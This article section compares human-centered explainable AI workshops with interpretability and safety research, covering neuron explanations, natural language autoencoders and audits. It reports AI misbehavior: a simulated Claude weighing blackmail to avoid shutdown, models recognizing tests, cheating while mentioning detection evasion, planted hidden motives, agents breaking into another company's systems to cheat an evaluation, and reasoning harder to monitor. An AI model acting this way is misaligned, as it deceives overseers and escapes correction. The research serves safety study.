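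The ACM listed two papers as citing the 2024 proposal. One is a design study of AI explanations for older people who live at home and share everyday tasks with others. The other is a 60-page survey of generative AI in self-adaptive systems, meaning software that adjusts its own behavior as conditions change. A survey that long may mention the proposal only in passing. A third paper, *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026), cites the 2023 proposal, which was written before agents became the workshop's theme. It is about explaining AI agents inside companies and draws on the experience of governance specialists at Credo AI, a firm that helps organizations oversee their AI systems. Three papers are too few to describe the whole readership, but they show that the proposals have reached people working on elderly care, software and corporate risk.

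## Interpretability research, AI safety and objections to the approach

The workshops began in 2021 with the complaint that machine learning researchers design explanations by their own intuition. A year later, Ehsan and colleagues wrote more sharply that developers tend to design explanations as if for people like themselves, and that the field had earned a reputation for "inmates running the asylum", a phrase they took from Miller. Ehsan and Riedl repeated the criticism in *Explainable AI Reloaded*, citing a 2020 study of deployed systems in which most explanations served engineers rather than end users.

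That study is older than ChatGPT, so it is weak evidence about current practice. Whether the charge holds also depends on who the explanation is for. An engineer is a fair judge of an explanation meant for other engineers, and much of mechanistic interpretability is done for such an audience. Specialists in that field study a neural network's internal components and activity to explain its behavior, mostly for other specialists.

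### Is opening the black box still realistic?

In *Explainable AI Reloaded*, Ehsan and Riedl answered the 2024 workshop's question about opening the black box. The paper begins with a story from February 2023, when a relative of Ehsan's, a high-school student they call Nadeem, asked whether ChatGPT could help with his homework. Ehsan tested it by asking for a summary of a paper he and Riedl had written. The summary was coherent, but it named the wrong authors and a conference where the paper had never appeared. It also listed three dimensions of the paper's framework (social, technical and cultural) when there were only two, a mistake Ehsan nearly missed even though the
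work was his own.

Nadeem had no way to find out why ChatGPT had produced these errors. The popular models run on their companies' servers, and users can't inspect them. Ehsan and Riedl argued that access would not help most people. Hundreds of billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, act together to produce each word. A layperson would need a picture or summary to make sense of them, and even then may have no use for it. Ehsan and Riedl cited OpenAI's research on what makes individual neurons respond, arguing that knowing what activates "neuron #2142" would not have helped Nadeem with his homework.

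Ehsan and Riedl call an AI system a "human-AI assemblage", because a model does no work until people give it inputs and use its outputs. Explaining only the model therefore leaves part of the system unexplained. A failure can also come from how people built the model. For example, one can examine who appeared in the training data to explain why a facial recognition system misclassified women of color more often than other people. Ehsan and Riedl propose judging explanations by their "actionability", meaning what a user can do with them: change the input, contest a decision, or learn when to use the system and when not to.

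Ehsan and Riedl described three ways to produce such explanations without examining the model's internals. Social transparency adds a record of colleagues' decisions. Rationale generation and similar methods use only the model's inputs and outputs. The third, for chatbots, is software that breaks a question into smaller ones whose answers the user can check more easily. If the chatbot gets those wrong, the user has reason to doubt the main answer. They cited a 2022 study, co-written by Riedl, as evidence that such questions help people judge whether to trust an answer.

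"Seamful" design shows users where the designers' assumptions fail to match the conditions of use. For example, a map of the wifi dead spots in a house helps people avoid them, though it does not improve the signal. An AI system trained on North American data and used in South Asia has such a mismatch, which a smooth interface would hide. A design team starts by imagining a breakdown and asks what the team would have to do to cause it. It then traces the causes to stages of the system's development and decides which mismatches to reveal. Ehsan and Riedl reported that, in a design study with 43 AI users, the method exposed a system's blind spots and gave people a place to start investigating. Such a study can show that people value the method, but not that they later make better decisions.

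Ehsan and Riedl were right that customers of commercial chatbots cannot inspect the models. The companies can, though, and anyone with the equipment can inspect an open-weight model, whose parameters are public. Ehsan and Riedl also claimed that people who did look inside a model would not understand what they saw. That prediction about research has proved less accurate.

### What researchers have found inside

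Both *Explainable AI Reloaded* and the 2024 proposal cite OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, a study from May 2023. A neuron is a small unit of a network, and its activation measures how strongly it responds to a piece of text. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) wanted to automate the slow work of inspecting neurons by hand. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain how AI works*, they showed GPT-4 passages of text along with a neuron's activations and had it write a short explanation of what the neuron responded to. GPT-4 then used the explanation to simulate the neuron's activations. The explanation scored higher the closer these were to the real ones.

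The team did this for all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, an older and much smaller model. The vast majority of the explanations scored poorly. A little over 1,000 neurons, about 0.3 percent, had explanations that scored at least 0.8, and OpenAI described most of those neurons as not very interesting. Humans wrote better explanations than GPT-4 did, and the method worked poorly on larger models. Even a high-scoring explanation covered only what activated a neuron, not what the neuron did next. For example, a neuron that responds to periods might be counting sentences or signaling that the next word needs a capital letter.

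On that evidence, Ehsan and Riedl had good reason to expect little from neurons. Nick Cammarata, who had the initial idea for the OpenAI study, has since become much more hopeful. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay for the interpretability company Goodfire, he recalls that the 2023 project found about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a newer open-weight model, he estimates that roughly 90 percent have one main function, counting each neuron's positive and negative activity separately, and that only 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood. He credits better tools and more modern models. He also argues that many neurons that seemed to have unrelated functions had developed them from a single original function. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later responded to "do it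 yourself", which does not contain "iy".

Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as a single job. Goodfire also has a commercial interest in the result. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work during talks about an acquisition or partnership. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the blogger testingthewaters (2026) pointed out that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the techniques work on models with unpublished designs.

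Researchers in a fellowship program at Anthropic also found neurons easier to interpret than earlier work had assumed. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used individual neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labeled examples. The neurons also helped an auditor find behavior that additional training had hidden in a model.

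Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) also describes a way to turn a model's activations into ordinary sentences. One copy of a language model receives activations from the model under study and writes a description of them. Another copy receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activations. Training rewards both copies when the rebuilt activations are close to the originals, so the description has to contain information about them. Anthropic says it developed the method because its earlier tools produced complex results that only trained researchers could interpret, a concern similar to those raised in HCXAI.

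The method also shows a gap in the argument about neuron #2142, because an explanation can help people who never read it. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages, and the autoencoders helped researchers find the training data responsible. A user who received such an answer could not have used a description of the model's activations, but would still benefit from the repair. The workshops' own question, "explainable to whom?", leads to the same conclusion, since engineers and auditors need explanations too.

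Interpretability researchers have moved closer to judging explanations by how useful they are. Anthropic's team had long aimed to fully understand the mechanisms inside neural networks, but Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* on December 3 that it now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Anthropic already runs production monitors based on tools that translate internal activity into text, though the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) had announced a similar change at Google DeepMind a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. This focus on usefulness resembles Ehsan and Riedl's standard of actionability, except that the people who act on the explanations are researchers.

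### Different aims and shared problems

The workshops study whether people can act on an AI system's output, contest it or rightly distrust it. Safety researchers also want to know whether a model is hiding what it does. In one Anthropic simulation, Claude learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and finds information it could use to blackmail the engineer. In some cases where Claude chose not to blackmail the engineer, its written reasoning mentioned no suspicion of a test, but the autoencoder's text described "a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". Good behavior in a test is less reassuring if the model has recognized the test, even if every user is satisfied with the model's explanations. Anthropic found signs of such recognition 16 percent of the time in a test for destructive actions during coding, and on 26 percent of the problems in a popular coding benchmark. In real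 conversations the figure was below 1 percent.

Both groups worry about over-trust. In the 2022 proposal, Ehsan and colleagues asked how to stop companies from "weaponizing" explanations, for instance through dark patterns, interface designs that steer people into choices they might not otherwise make. They distinguished this from accidental harm, when a well-meant explanation triggers a cognitive bias and people trust the system too much. They also blamed incentives, since an organization that puts growth and AI adoption first has little reason to encourage doubt. They were also concerned about "ethics washing", or paying lip service to ethics, which would include publishing explanations mainly to look responsible.

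Safety researchers have to consider that the model itself may produce a misleading account. Lindsey cites AI systems' attempts to cover up disallowed actions as one reason for his team's new priorities. When Claude Mythos Preview cheated on a training task, the autoencoder's text referred to ways of avoiding detection. Rules for honest interface design would not prevent misleading accounts of this kind, because designers don't write them.

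Both groups are interested in audits but use the word differently. The 2025 workshop connected explainability with algorithmic auditing and public policy, which mainly concern how organizations answer for their systems. At Anthropic, an audit is a search for unwanted motives in a model. In one exercise, researchers trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to have a hidden motive behind dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe. Auditors with the autoencoders identified the motive 12 to 15 percent of the time, compared with less than 3 percent for those without them. This is a clear improvement, but the auditors still failed in at least 85 percent of attempts, even though the fault had been planted deliberately. Anthropic was also examining its own model with its own tool. It has released the code, along with trained autoencoders for several open models, so outsiders can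 check the method but cannot use it on Claude. The workshops' questions about accountability apply to this work as much as to loan or hiring systems.

With AI agents, the two kinds of explanation complement each other. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes, small detectors that check a model's activations for signs of reward hacking. A model is reward hacking when it earns a high score by cheating instead of doing the task. Goodfire's main example was an incident in July 2026, when hundreds of OpenAI agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face to learn how to get away with cheating on an evaluation. A probe can detect that an agent is probably cheating, but it cannot show an office worker what will happen if the agent merges two customer accounts, which is the kind of question the 2026 workshop raised. Even a clear forecast of the consequences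 does not protect the worker if the agent is doing something other than what it reports.

Despite these common interests, there is little sign that safety researchers use the workshops' publications. The citations that are easy to trace go the other way, from the 2024 proposal by Ehsan and colleagues to OpenAI's neuron study. The ACM's February 2025 list of works citing that proposal contains two papers, neither of them about AI safety. This suggests little contact but does not prove there was none, because the list is early and the larger OpenAlex totals may include some safety papers.

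### Objections and replies

The objections below concern the human-centered approach. None of the interpretability and safety works discussed here criticizes the workshops themselves, including how the organizers chose papers or ran the meetings.

The oldest objection is that a convincing explanation may be false. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects the process that produced the output, and plausible if it seems sensible to the reader. The *Frogger* rationales were meant only to be plausible. In *Explainable AI Reloaded*, Ehsan and Riedl defend this with an idea from the philosopher Jerry Fodor: people communicate well by putting their thoughts into words, although the words do not correspond one-to-one to events in the brain. An AI system's explanation could likewise be useful without describing the system's inner workings. This defense works when the user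 can check the result by other means, but not when the explanation is the main reason to believe the result. For example, a plausible account of how ChatGPT had identified who wrote Ehsan's paper would only have made the names it invented more credible.

Looking inside a model does not guarantee faithful explanations either. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), Huang, Geiger and colleagues tested whether the neurons in OpenAI's study responded to all text about the concept they were said to represent, and to no other text. They also intervened on neurons to see whether they played a causal role in how the model handled the concept. Even the explanations with the highest confidence had high error rates, and the neurons they described had little or no causal effect.

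Anthropic's autoencoders have the same problem. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that training does not explicitly reward faithful explanations. The explanations sometimes include invented details. For example, one attributed the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" to a text that did not contain it. Researchers can catch such a mistake by rereading the text, but a false statement about the model's reasoning is much harder to check. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore confirmed their case studies with other methods. Designers of explanations for ordinary users need the same kind of check, because users can be satisfied with an explanation that is false.

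Critics can also object that without shared measures nobody can tell whether the approach is succeeding. Ehsan and colleagues were aware of this problem in 2022. They considered existing tools, including an eight-item questionnaire on people's satisfaction with explanations, too crude to capture who needs an explanation, why, where and when. They wanted evaluation methods that would transfer between settings, but also warned that standard metrics could have pitfalls. In effect, they reply that one score cannot suit both a radiologist and a loan applicant. Cammarata similarly doubts that a single "cleanliness" score for neurons is very important, but he included a rough figure because early reviewers felt lost without one.

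The reply justifies using different measures in different settings, but not having no measures at all. Ehsan and Riedl's own standard, actionability, describes what people can do with an explanation, but not whether they do the right thing. The sales-tool study, for example, had no correct price to judge people's decisions against. Researchers could decide in advance what counts as a good decision in each setting, then compare people who have the explanation with people who don't. Anthropic's auditing exercise worked this way. Google DeepMind's team has also turned to testable "proxy tasks" that stand in for the safety problems it cares about, according to Nanda's talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*.

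A related complaint is that the field produces frameworks faster than it tests them. The organizers' questions of who, why, where and when form one framework. Others are the four elements of social transparency, seamful design, and the framework proposed in the paper that ChatGPT summarized badly. The evidence behind social transparency and seamful design comes mainly from interviews and design sessions with a few dozen people. Defenders can answer that a framework is a list of things to look for, which designers can use before anyone has measured its benefits. They can also point out that the technical methods have a poor record. In *Explainable AI Reloaded*, Ehsan and Riedl cite user studies that found popular explanation techniques ineffective or potentially risky. Those studies are a good reason to try alternatives, but they don't show that the alternatives work. Showing that would require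 studies of workers using a tool with and without the new features for long enough that the novelty wears off.

The most important objection for AI safety is that users cannot detect hidden misbehavior from explanations alone. Ehsan and Riedl did not design any of their three alternatives to detect it. Colleagues can record only what they notice, and designers can reveal only the mismatches they anticipate. Small test questions can expose a chatbot's ignorance, but a model that conceals something could answer them all correctly. A model's written reasoning may also show users less of what matters in future. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

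Ehsan and Riedl never claimed their methods would catch a deceptive model, and they wrote that human-centered XAI would not solve every problem. A stronger reply is that detection also depends on people, because somebody has to read a monitor's output and decide what to do. Anthropic's researchers look for recurring themes in the autoencoders' text instead of relying on single statements, and they try to confirm what they find before fully trusting it. They know the tool's weaknesses because they built it. A security analyst who gets an alarm mid-shift about an AI agent lacks that knowledge and may ignore the alarm for the same reasons analysts in Ehsan's firewall case ignored accurate advice.
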